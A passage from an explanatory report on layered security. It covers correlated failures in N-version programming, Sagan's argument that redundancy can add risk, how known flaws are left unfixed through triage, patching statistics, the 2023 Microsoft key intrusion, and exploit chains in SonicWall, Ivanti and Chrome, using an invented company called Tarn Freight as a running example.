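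The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this difficulty "the catch 22 of close calls", according to a Hudson Institute paper that discusses false alarms of nuclear attack. Such an alarm, like the Goldsboro accident, can be read as a success or as a warning. At Tarn, comparing the number of attacks each layer caught with the number that reached it can separate the two readings.

That count is hardest to get for the last layer, because few attacks reach it. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, shows how little a short record can prove. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the last scanner stopped all 30 attachments that reached it, its true miss rate could still be about 10 per cent. A scanner with that miss rate would have about a 4 per cent chance of stopping 30 in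 a row.

With all three scanners working, only about one malicious attachment a year would reach the recipient's computer, so collecting even this record would take thirty years. Tarn could collect results faster by sending test files directly to the last scanner. But the rule of three assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, and the test files may not include the trick a real attacker uses. A perfect record is also little evidence of whether the scanners fail independently. If the last scanner has checked only attachments that were easy to catch, nobody yet knows whether it would catch a locked archive.

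### Twenty-seven programs for one job

An obvious way to make layers independent is to have different people build them. This matters particularly in software, because a mistake in a program's design is present in every copy from the start, whereas two pumps of the same make will usually wear out at different times, so a spare pump gives real protection. To avoid shared mistakes, *N*-version programming has several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978.

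In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at their two universities to write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students had to work alone. They produced 27 programs, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, and each had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

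They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, but their individual failure rates imply only about 127 such cases if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent level of confidence, and the result was strong enough to reject it at almost any level.

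Some of the mistakes were ones that several competent people might make independently. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works on paper but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Sharing a university did not explain this, since all the common faults examined involved programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also shared several faults with others.

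Supporters of *N*-version programming objected strongly. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students argued that the programs were small classroom exercises, that the testing was inadequate, and that the students had followed no proper method for building diverse software. They said better practice would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

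Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voting system's reliability depends on whether its programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults was the wrong test. They had found that quite different faults could cause programs to fail together. UCLA had not reported a test of independence. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed much of the design, which in their view left the programmers less room to differ. They also noted that a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of their critics, had rejected independence too.

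Knight and Leveson make the stronger case that using separate programmers is not enough to make programs fail independently. The tenfold excess is harder to generalise, because it comes from students solving one small problem, and Knight and Leveson themselves warned that other applications might give different results. Later work made an easy remedy look less likely. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) built a formal model of why programs fail together, and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would probably do little to reduce the faults responsible.

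US regulators expect a critical system on an airliner to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. An engineer could instead multiply small failure rates to reach one in a billion, but this assumes that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at this level either.

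*N*-version programming used to have limited appeal because each extra program cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheaper, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting again with many implementations of one specification. But cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent. If people working from the same specification make the same mistakes, several programs from one model may well contain the same mistakes too.

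### How another layer can add risk

If adding a layer leaves the others unchanged, the layers together cannot miss more attacks than the best of them misses alone, so the new layer at worst adds no protection. Sagan argues that adding a layer often changes the others.

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) sets out the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument.

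The first is a shared cause. Norman's example is a DC-10 airliner accident that destroyed the part of the fuselage holding all three supposedly redundant hydraulic lines. Guards can also introduce shared causes, because any one of them might be working for the attackers, and a traitor who can open the gate from inside may make all the other guards irrelevant. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being a traitor, a force of five has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18 per cent chance.

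People also take less care when they know that others are checking. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that they missed the error partly because there were so many of them. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one crash whether fewer reviewers would have caught it.

Finally, protection can encourage bolder behaviour. Norman describes operators willing to run a machine past its first limit because they know a second detector will stop it. Suppose a new layer cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If the company then feels safe enough to expose ten times as many systems to attackers, and attracts ten times as many attacks, it will suffer as many breaches as before. This mechanism is the closest to normalisation of deviance, and to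 the Tarn engineers' decision to leave the login flaw open.

Sagan's critics mostly accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards do best, at 84 per cent, and six provide no protection. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. If that reduction is 15 per cent, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. If it is 5 per cent, overall effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there across the range he plotted.

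Bunn also gave reasons why adding guards might make each guard more effective. Guards who would run away if they expected to lose may stand and fight as part of a larger force. A larger force can also post people in pairs, so no insider is alone at a critical point. A single traitor among five guards facing three attackers could decide the fight, but one among twenty probably could not. Nobody had published data on how strong these effects were, so Bunn recommended measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already held.

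Other replies questioned the focus on numbers. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred an approach based on risk assessment. Westrum (2004), in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, thought that a site's culture mattered more and that extra guards would not improve a bad one much. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Like Bunn's curves, the simulation shows what follows from its assumptions but not how real guards behave.

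Sagan's argument is therefore best read as a warning against assuming that adding a layer always helps. It doesn't show that defenders usually have too many layers.

### Why layers are still worth having

The experiment that did most to discredit the assumption of independence also shows why layers are useful. In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on average in about 0.07 per cent of cases, while groups of three that voted failed in about 0.004 per cent. Voting therefore cut failures about seventeenfold, whereas the measured failure rates imply a cut of more than 600-fold if the programs had been independent. In NASA's study, the improvement from voting was about thirtyfold. The product rule would have badly underestimated the danger, but there would have been many more failures without the backups.

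Tarn's scanners show the same thing on a smaller scale. Even with the locked archives, three scanners together miss 5 per cent of malicious attachments, while one alone misses 10 per cent. That 5 per cent is much worse than the 0.1 per cent Tarn might have hoped for, but the two extra scanners still halve the number of breaches.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, doubt that any single safety technique for advanced AI could be reliable enough to need no backup, partly because fallible people and machines have to put every technique into practice. They compare one technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail 10 per cent of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

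Most real systems fall between these extremes. Ten layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will stop more than a single layer that misses 1 per cent, as long as fewer than about one attack in a hundred can defeat all ten. An organisation choosing between them needs to estimate that share, which it cannot do by testing the layers one at a time.

The same reasoning can change which layer is worth buying. Imagine that Tarn has only the provider's scanner, which misses 10 per cent of malicious attachments, including all those in locked archives, which make up 5 per cent of the total. One product misses only the locked archives. Another misses 30 per cent of all malicious attachments, but works so differently that its misses are independent of the provider's. Tarn would let through 5 per cent of malicious attachments if it added the first product and only 3 per cent if it added the second,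 even though the second product's own miss rate is six times higher.

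## How do organisations come to live with known security weaknesses?

Most large organisations know of more weaknesses in their computers than they can repair, so they need a routine for choosing which to fix first, which security teams call triage. People adjust a flaw's score, extend the deadline for fixing it or renew an exception, usually for sensible reasons. These decisions leave the flaw in place, though few of the people involved ever declare it acceptable.

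### One flaw in the queue

Suppose Tarn Freight reforms its patching after the break-in. It replaces the fourteen-day rule with deadlines based on severity scores. Engineers get seven days to fix a flaw rated 9 or above, thirty days for one rated 7 to 8.9, and ninety days for one rated 4 to 6.9. The portal now accepts documents from customers and opens them in a sandbox.

In March a scanner, a program that compares installed software with lists of known flaws, finds one that could let a malicious file take control of the document reader. The flaw's published score is 8.1, so Tarn has thirty days to fix it. An analyst points out that the reader runs in the sandbox, where an intruder would gain little, and lowers the score to 5.9. CVSS allows such adjustments for local conditions, and this one is reasonable. The deadline moves to June. Tarn's ticketing system stores the new score but has no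 field for the reason, so it doesn't record that the lower score depends on the sandbox.

New flaws rated 7 or above keep arriving, so the engineers don't reach the document reader until its deadline is close. They then find that the repaired version garbles customs forms, and the portal's manager applies for an exception. She has to name a "compensating control", a measure that makes up for the missing fix, and she writes "sandbox". The head of IT sees a medium flaw with a control in place and approves the exception for six months. The organisation has now counted the sandbox twice, first to rate the flaw medium and then to justify leaving it open, but nobody has tested whether the sandbox would contain this attack.

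In September the team that runs the sandbox lets the programs inside it reach the company's network, because the portal has to print delivery labels. That team has never seen the exception, which Tarn files under the document reader. When the exception expires in December, a new head of IT reads on the form that the flaw is rated medium, that a control is in place and that nine months have passed without an incident, so he renews the exception for a year. Because of the September change, the flaw should now be scored close to its original rating, but the form doesn't show that.

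### Silent monitors and ignored alarms

At Equifax, the credit-reporting company, a failed control went unnoticed until after intruders had got in. *The Rest of the Cybersecurity Story* (Madnick, 2022) describes how the 2017 attack exposed the personal details of 148 million people. The intruders entered through a flaw in a website. Equifax had a system for spotting suspicious traffic, but it had been unable to read that traffic for at least nine months because its security certificates had expired. A monitor in that state raises no alarms, so the network looks much the same as one with no intruders. Equifax discovered the attack only when it repaired the monitor.

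The certificates had lapsed partly because nobody was responsible for all of them. Equifax had hundreds, perhaps thousands, and the managers of separate applications tracked the expiry dates by hand. Someone had proposed a central, automated system, but those managers did not consider it a priority. Each manager looked after only a few certificates, but the monitoring that protected the whole company depended on those certificates being valid.

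Alarms can also fail because people stop believing them. Schneier warned that false positives wear down a team's diligence. Ray Dillinger, a commenter on his essay, offered a familiar kind of anecdote about a client who had lost a company's entire email archive. The client reported "an error message" but was astonished when Dillinger asked what the message was. An analyst who has closed twenty harmless alerts has some reason to close the next one if it looks the same, but a capable intruder tries to make the alerts from a real attack look like the harmless ones.

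### "Semiconscious" decisions

Stuart Madnick, who founded the cybersecurity research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, calls choices like those at Equifax "semiconscious" because people make them without considering what might follow, as when someone decides not to replace a faulty alarm. His group studied many cyberattacks, and he reports that every major one resulted from such decisions. In *Why Small Cybersecurity Decisions Can Expose Companies to Cyberattacks* (2022), he adds that the group counted at least 18 such decisions in a single case, made by people from middle management up to the board, and that managers had ignored warning signs in almost every case.

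The Equifax history is good evidence that small decisions can combine in this way. The claim about every major attack has much weaker support, because neither article gives the number of attacks studied, explains how the group chose them, or compares the victims with companies that escaped. If nine in ten large companies let some certificates expire, about nine in ten victims will have done so too, even if expired certificates make no difference. The researchers also knew which decisions had ended badly, and knowing this makes it easier to see a warning in each of them.

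The term also covers several kinds of behaviour. Madnick writes that Equifax's managers purposely kept the vulnerable website out of an annual audit that it would probably have failed, which sounds like a fully conscious decision.

### How much gets fixed

The most widely cited figures on patching come from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), including more than 22,000 breaches (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*). Attackers exploited a vulnerability to get in in 31 per cent of the cases where Verizon knew the method of entry, up from 20 per cent the year before. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was more common than using stolen passwords.

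Verizon also looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which attackers are known to use.

| | Previous edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of catalogue flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |

Multiplying the first row by the third suggests that a typical organisation fixed about as many flaws as before, even though it had more to fix. Thirty-eight per cent of 11 flaws is about four, and so is 26 per cent of 16. The estimate is rough, because a median and an overall percentage don't strictly multiply, but it gives some reason to doubt that these results show growing neglect.

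Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, reaches the same conclusion. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 per cent of instances were still open, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. About 9 per cent seemed unlikely ever to be closed. Organisations still closed more instances than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, but the total number of instances had risen in one year from 296 million to 527 million.

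Qualys sells the kind of automated repair that Abbasi recommends, and its totals rise whenever CISA lists more flaws or customers scan more machines. Its data also went into Verizon's report, so the two sources are not independent. But the figures show customers working harder and still falling behind, which is evidence against blaming the backlog on laziness.

Abbasi's nine days appears to be the time taken to repair one machine, and Verizon's 43 days the time taken to repair a flaw completely. A company might patch 190 of its 200 servers within a week but take months to patch the last ten, and an intruder may need only one of those ten.

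Weaknesses that organisations leave to their suppliers last even longer. Help Net Security reports that only 23 per cent of the outside companies in Verizon's data had fully fixed gaps in multi-factor authentication, the second login check, for which Tarn uses a code from a phone. For weak passwords and badly set permissions, it took nearly eight months to resolve half of the findings. Suppliers and other third parties were involved in almost half of all breaches. A company that depends on a supplier's login check can ask for repairs but usually can't make them itself, and the supplier has less to lose.

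All of these figures predate the recent surge in flaws discovered with AI, which is already burdening the people who receive reports of new flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that programmes at cURL (widely used networking software) and HackerOne (a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws) closed because of the backlog.

### The case for leaving most flaws alone

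Attackers ignore most published flaws. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study by the security research firm Cyentia and the incident-response association FIRST, examined 237,687 published vulnerabilities and 8.6 million observations of daily attack activity. It found evidence of exploitation for only about 6 per cent of the vulnerabilities. Half of the exploited flaws were attacked in no more than one organisation in 5,000, and fewer than 5 per cent were attacked in more than one in ten. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gives a similar share of 5 to 7 per cent and reports that about 110 new flaws are published every day.

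Severity scores are a poor way to find the few flaws that matter. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a company that fixes everything rated 7 or above may have to fix more than half of all published flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which Empirical's team helped to create, instead estimates how likely attackers are to use each flaw. When Cyentia tested the third version, fixing every flaw with an estimated probability of at least 10 per cent covered 80 per cent of those that attackers used, and half of the flaws fixed were ones that attackers used. EPSS could match the protection of the "7 or above" rule with a sixth of the work.

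The fifth version of EPSS, released in June 2026, rates more than 318,000 flaws. In its developers' own test it scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a scale where guessing gets about 0.025 and perfection is 1. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (NIST, 2025) says that EPSS has known inaccurate values. All such systems learn from attacks that someone has noticed, so they probably underrate flaws that intruders use quietly against a few targets.

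Even so, the argument for ranking is strong. A team with time for 160 repairs will prevent more harm by ranking them than by making them in order of arrival. Repairs also carry risks, as Tarn found with its customs forms. An organisation that refused to tolerate any known weakness would have to keep its systems offline much of the time.

But EPSS estimates the danger of a single flaw worldwide and doesn't take Tarn's sandbox into account. Suppose that Tarn has forty exceptions like the one for the document reader, and that each flaw has a 3 per cent chance of being attacked there in the coming year. Each flaw deserves its low rank, but if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 per cent. Because all forty exceptions depend on the same sandbox, testing it would probably do Tarn more good than fixing any one of the flaws.

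Ranking therefore works well when someone checks the layers it depends on. If those layers have weakened and nobody has looked, all the decisions that relied on them are wrong at once, and Tarn's engineers could be in serious danger even if they could defend every item on their list.

A period without attacks is a poor substitute for checking a flaw. Cyentia found that half of the flaws that attackers eventually use are first attacked within 139 days of publication. If a new flaw has a 6 per cent chance of ever being used, it still has a chance of about 3 per cent after 139 days without an attack. Some flaws are first attacked much later, and 38 per cent of current exploitation attempts in Cyentia's data were aimed at flaws published more than ten years earlier.

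### Microsoft's old key

CVSS and EPSS rate published software flaws, so neither would have given much warning of the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email, which depended on an old key that Microsoft had failed to retire and a software error it did not know about. The best account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated major incidents for the US government.

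When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who steals the key can issue tokens that look genuine. In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board links to China, forged tokens with a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 individual accounts around the world. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

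Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It ran separate identity systems for consumers and businesses, and had automated key replacement in the business system. It intended to do the same for the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, but in the meantime staff replaced its keys infrequently and by hand. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual work, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys entirely, even though the automatic replacement still wasn't ready. Microsoft also had no alarm to warn the responsible teams that a key in use was getting old.

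A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But customers had asked for one place where their software could find the current keys for both the consumer and business systems, and Microsoft provided it without adequately updating the code that distinguished them. As a result, without Microsoft knowing, its business email accepted passes signed with a consumer key. The old key and the faulty check together gave the intruders access to essentially any mailbox in the service.

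The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when software opened mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The rule relied on a log included in the department's premium licence, which few other victims, if any, had bought. The Commerce Department had not, and when Microsoft later switched on the log there, it recorded only new activity.

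Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, but still did not know the answer when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Storm-0558 also broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, using the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. The engineer's device was already compromised when Microsoft connected it. Microsoft suspects the two intrusions are related but has no direct evidence.

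The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It listed several points at which the attack could have failed. Microsoft could have kept replacing keys by hand, finished the system for replacing them automatically, or set an alarm for old keys. It could also have noticed the faulty check or looked for passes that its own system had not issued. The Board thought that any one of these failings might be understandable alone, but that together they showed that Microsoft had neglected security and risk management.

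A review that starts from a disaster will always find points at which someone could have prevented it, but the Board's judgement is more convincing because it also compared Microsoft with other providers. Those competitors had planned for the theft of a key. After a campaign of attacks in 2009, which investigators have linked to the same group, Google rebuilt its identity system so that it could check many passes against a database of those it had issued. It also automated the replacement of keys where it could. Amazon and Oracle had different protections against forged or stolen credentials.

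### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had already announced a programme of reforms, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the Board's report appeared the following April, the company's president, Brad Smith, testified before a committee of Congress. He accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised, according to The Star's *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity* (2024). The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that he also deflected some of the criticism. Smith (2024) announced in *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* that security would count in performance reviews across the company.

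Microsoft's technical changes dealt with both links in the attack. TechTarget reported that the company had begun creating, storing and automatically replacing the signing keys for both identity systems in dedicated hardware. By April 2025, according to SecurityWeek, Microsoft was using strengthened code to check 90 per cent of the passes for its own applications. Microsoft described five of the initiative's 28 objectives as nearly complete and said another 11 had made significant progress. In November 2025 it still listed the protection of signing keys under "significant progress".

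These are Microsoft's own assessments, but Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board, gives some outside support. He wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to clear out old technology and improve basic security. It is harder to tell from progress reports whether the culture has changed, because a company can finish all 28 objectives and still postpone the next awkward repair.

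### Overload or normalisation?

The patching backlog looks more like a lack of capacity than normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense. In Abbasi's records, repairs got faster from 2022 to 2024, then slowed in 2025 as the load jumped by 78 per cent. If standards had relaxed, repairs would more likely have slowed steadily, without such a jump in the load. Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse for the supplier figures, because suppliers can usually turn on a second login check without waiting for someone else's patch.

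Repair statistics don't show what people in these organisations believed, and overload may turn into normalisation. A team first misses a deadline because it is short of staff, and a few years later nobody thinks of the deadline as real. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving the team three more engineers. An overloaded team would know which old flaws they should start on, whereas a team that has normalised its backlog would put them on new projects.

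At Equifax, keeping a website out of an audit was closer to evasion than to a sincere change of standard. Managers kept putting off the known problem of expired certificates, but Madnick doesn't describe anyone studying the risk and judging it acceptable.

Microsoft's case is closer to Vaughan's account. Microsoft had a plan for retiring the key and knew that it had stopped replacing keys. It was under pressure to avoid another outage, and without an alarm for old keys its managers could easily lose sight of the problem. But the Board describes a single decision to stop replacing keys, which Microsoft never reversed, and no series of reviews in which each delay justified the next. It doesn't report that anyone took the lack of harm as proof of safety, or left the key in use because they expected the separation between consumer and business mail to contain the damage. The Board did conclude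 that Microsoft had drifted from Bill Gates's 2002 instruction to put security ahead of new features. This resembles normalisation, but the Board says little about how the drift happened.

Tarn's exception, invented for the purpose, fits better than either real case. The company had its own deadline, its staff openly accepted the delay for reasons they believed, and the new head of IT counted nine months without incident in the exception's favour. He also couldn't see that another team had opened up the sandbox. Only repetition is missing, and the exception comes up for renewal again next December.

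## How does an exploit chain get through several layers?

Tarn Freight left the flaw in its document reader unfixed because an intruder who used it would still be inside the sandbox. That reasoning fails if the intruder also knows a way out, and attackers who build exploit chains look for one.

### What each link needs and gives

A vulnerability's place in a chain depends on the access an attacker needs to use it and the access it provides. That access might be a password, the right to run a program, a connection to an internal service or a secret key.

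*CVE-2026-0286 PAN-OS*, a notice from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw that lets an administrator run any command as root, the account with complete control of a machine. The company scored it 6 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs an administrator's account, which is sensible for the flaw by itself, since few people have such an account and they can already change most of the firewall's settings. But someone who could act as an administrator without a password could use this flaw to take over the device.

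If one flaw lets an attacker turn access A into access B, and another turns B into C, using both flaws in that order gets the attacker from A to C, even though the second flaw was scored on the assumption that few people have B.

Checking combinations of flaws is much more work than scoring each flaw. Tarn's forty exceptions need forty scores, but they make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, because the flaws are on unconnected machines or give access that the others don't need. Tarn's engineers would have to examine them all to find the dangerous ones, and even then an attacker might start with a zero-day that isn't on the list.

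### Two flaws in SonicWall's appliances

SonicWall's SMA1000 is an appliance at the edge of a company's network that checks remote workers before letting them in. On 1 September 2026, SonicWall warned customers that attackers were using two zero-days in the appliance together, SC Media reported. The first, which had the highest possible severity, let someone without a login reach restricted functions by sending requests that the appliance would process on their behalf. The second let a logged-in administrator run commands on the appliance's operating system.

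The first flaw bypassed the login check, and the second let anyone who could manage the appliance take control of the underlying computer. On its own, the second flaw would mainly have been a risk to companies with a dishonest administrator or a stolen password. Combined with the first, it gave outsiders control of the machine that regulates access to the network.

Attackers had been using a similar pair of flaws in the same product since at least 22 June. The Hacker News' *SonicWall SMA Zero-Days Exploited Before Disclosure to Gain Root Access* (2026) gives their scores as 10.0 and 7.2. The attack also depended on a weakness with no score. According to Help Net Security's *SonicWall SMA zero-days were exploited weeks before disclosure* (2026), the appliance contained a database with a built-in administrator password that anyone could guess. The database normally accepted connections only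 from inside the appliance, which may be why the weak password had seemed tolerable. The first flaw let the attackers tunnel to the database from the internet. From there they reached an internal control service, where the second flaw gave them root access.

The security company Volexity examined two compromised appliances and found that the intruders seemed to have had less success in reaching other systems from them. SC Media reports that by August CISA had confirmed that ransomware gangs were using the same pair of flaws. The September flaws were new, but by then SonicWall and its customers knew that attackers were breaking into this product by combining a flaw that bypassed the login with one that ran commands.

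### Ivanti's half-delivered fix

In the first week of October 2026, Volexity found intruders in another remote-access appliance, Ivanti's Connect Secure. Help Net Security's *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (2026) describes three links in the chain. The first bypassed the login check. The second let the intruders put their own file on the appliance. The third exploited an internal program that ran with full rights and failed to check the settings it used, which gave the intruders root access.

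The second and third flaws seem modest on their own because each requires an account. Help Net Security reports that an attacker needs a user's account for one and an account on the appliance itself for the other, but the first flaw in the chain removed the need for a password.

Even the first flaw, which iTnews pointed out let people run commands without logging in, scored only 8.6, which counts as high rather than critical. Tarn's rules would allow thirty days to repair a flaw with that score. CISA listed the flaw on 13 October and gave federal agencies until the 16th.

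Ivanti's security staff had already found part of the first flaw, and the company had fixed that part in release 25.1.3.0 in July. It was still adapting the fix for its other supported versions (backporting) when the attacks began. Cybernews' *Ivanti's three-headed zero-day exploited in wild, CISA says patch now* (2026) notes that Ivanti started alerting customers to the zero-days on 13 October, almost three months after its first discovery.

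The "fully patched" appliance that Volexity examined was running the latest version in the older 22.8 series. According to Clubic's *Ivanti livre les derniers correctifs pour les failles zero-day exploitées*, the 25.1.3 releases were not vulnerable to the other two flaws either. Customers who had moved to the July release were therefore apparently safe from the whole chain, while those who had installed every update to the older series were still exposed.

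Backporting takes time, and a company that supports several versions has to finish the fix for one of them first. Holding back the July release until every version was ready would have left more customers exposed. But the release left customers on the older versions in a patch gap that they had no reason to suspect and could do little about. There is no public account of how the attackers found the flaw, and no evidence that they compared the July release with an older one, though they could have.

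Early reports counted two of the three flaws as fixed on 13 October, but Ivanti later gave the file flaw its own identifier, and released fixes for it and the third flaw on 29 October. Clubic reports that the first fix was already in testing when the other flaws were discovered, so Ivanti released it without waiting for the rest. That fix blocked attackers without an account, but someone with a valid account might still have been able to use the remaining two flaws for another sixteen days.

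The intruders also got past Ivanti's integrity checker, which is meant to expose intrusions by looking for unexpected changes to the files on an appliance's disk. They installed no malware, changed the appliance's code only in memory, restored the settings they had altered and removed their traces from the logs, so the checker found nothing wrong. In SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*, Justin Moore of the security firm Arctic Wolf warned that a clean result from Ivanti's own tool did not prove that an appliance had not been compromised. CISA said that confirming an intrusion required examining the device's memory and network traffic.

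The intruders left so little behind by running the entire chain again for every command. An intruder usually benefits from keeping each gain, as the arithmetic of Tarn's portal showed, but this group could give up its position because its chain was reliable enough to repeat. Restarting the appliance would have removed nothing that the intruders needed.

Volexity discovered the attack by analysing the appliance's memory with software that it also sells. It had confirmed one victim when it published its findings, and Ivanti said a limited number of customers were affected. The intruders had gone after administrators' passwords and the recovery keys for encrypted disks, apparently to prepare for a wider break-in. The appliance's own layers had failed, but monitoring from outside them worked, and the victim's defenders and Volexity stopped the intruders before they got further.

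According to Rapid7, another security company, attackers had already broken into Connect Secure around December 2023. They used two zero-days, one to bypass the login and one to run commands as root.

### Browser fixes that anyone could read

Any web page can contain code from strangers, so browser makers confine that code in several ways. In Chrome and other browsers built from the Chromium source code, such as Microsoft Edge, an engine called V8 runs the page's code and keeps its data inside a reserved region of memory. V8 runs in a part of the browser called the renderer, which has very few rights on the computer, and Windows enforces those limits.

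In late August 2026 the security company Proofpoint found spies using a ready-made set of exploits that got through all of this. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) traces the chain, which needed only that the victim open a link in an email:

- An error in the way V8 speeds up code made it mistake one kind of data for another. This defeated the engine's checks on what a page's code may touch, and let a malicious page read and change memory anywhere inside the reserved region.
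- A flaw in the barrier around that region, known as the V8 sandbox, let the attackers run their own code in the renderer.
- A flaw in Windows then raised the renderer's privileges, which let the attackers start a program outside the browser's confinement.

An attacker could use the Windows flaw only after getting code to run on the computer, and the two browser flaws made that possible. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* (2026) gives severity scores of 8.8 for the engine flaw and 7.8 for the Windows flaw. The whole chain could let an attacker take control of a computer when its user visited a malicious page.

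Chromium's developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix before it is released. They added the fix for the engine flaw to the source code on 7 August but did not release it in the stable version until 3 September. Proofpoint saw the first attack on 28 August, three weeks after the fix became public and six days before ordinary users could install it. The fix for the V8 sandbox was also public but unreleased at the time. Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked backwards from the two fixes to find the flaws.

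Proofpoint calls these "patch-gap" zero-days because Chromium's developers knew about both flaws while users had no fix to install. Users could protect themselves only by avoiding the page. The developers controlled how long the gap lasted, but a shorter gap would have left less time for testing, and an update that breaks websites also does harm.

The Windows exploit in the chain worked only on older versions, most of which Microsoft no longer supported. Its main component carried a date from 2025 that did not look forged, so Proofpoint suspects that the developer reused an existing exploit. Anyone who kept an old version of Windows because the browser seemed to protect it had lost the last layer of protection before the browser failed.

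Proofpoint observed four espionage groups, at least two of them aligned with China, using the kit within days of one another. It doesn't know how they all obtained it. Their targets included American aerospace companies, mining firms and charities. The groups seemed to be in a hurry, because they set up the websites that delivered the attack on the day they used them or only a few days before. Security software also had several good chances to notice the kit during its usual final step. Notes and test records left in the code suggest that the developer had help from AI, though Proofpoint says that no single item proves it.

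### A five-month-old Linux flaw

Administrators manage many firewalls through a web page. On some Palo Alto Networks firewalls, that page runs on PHP, a programming language better known for its use in websites. The security firm Hacktron observed that most people don't think of their firewall as a PHP server.

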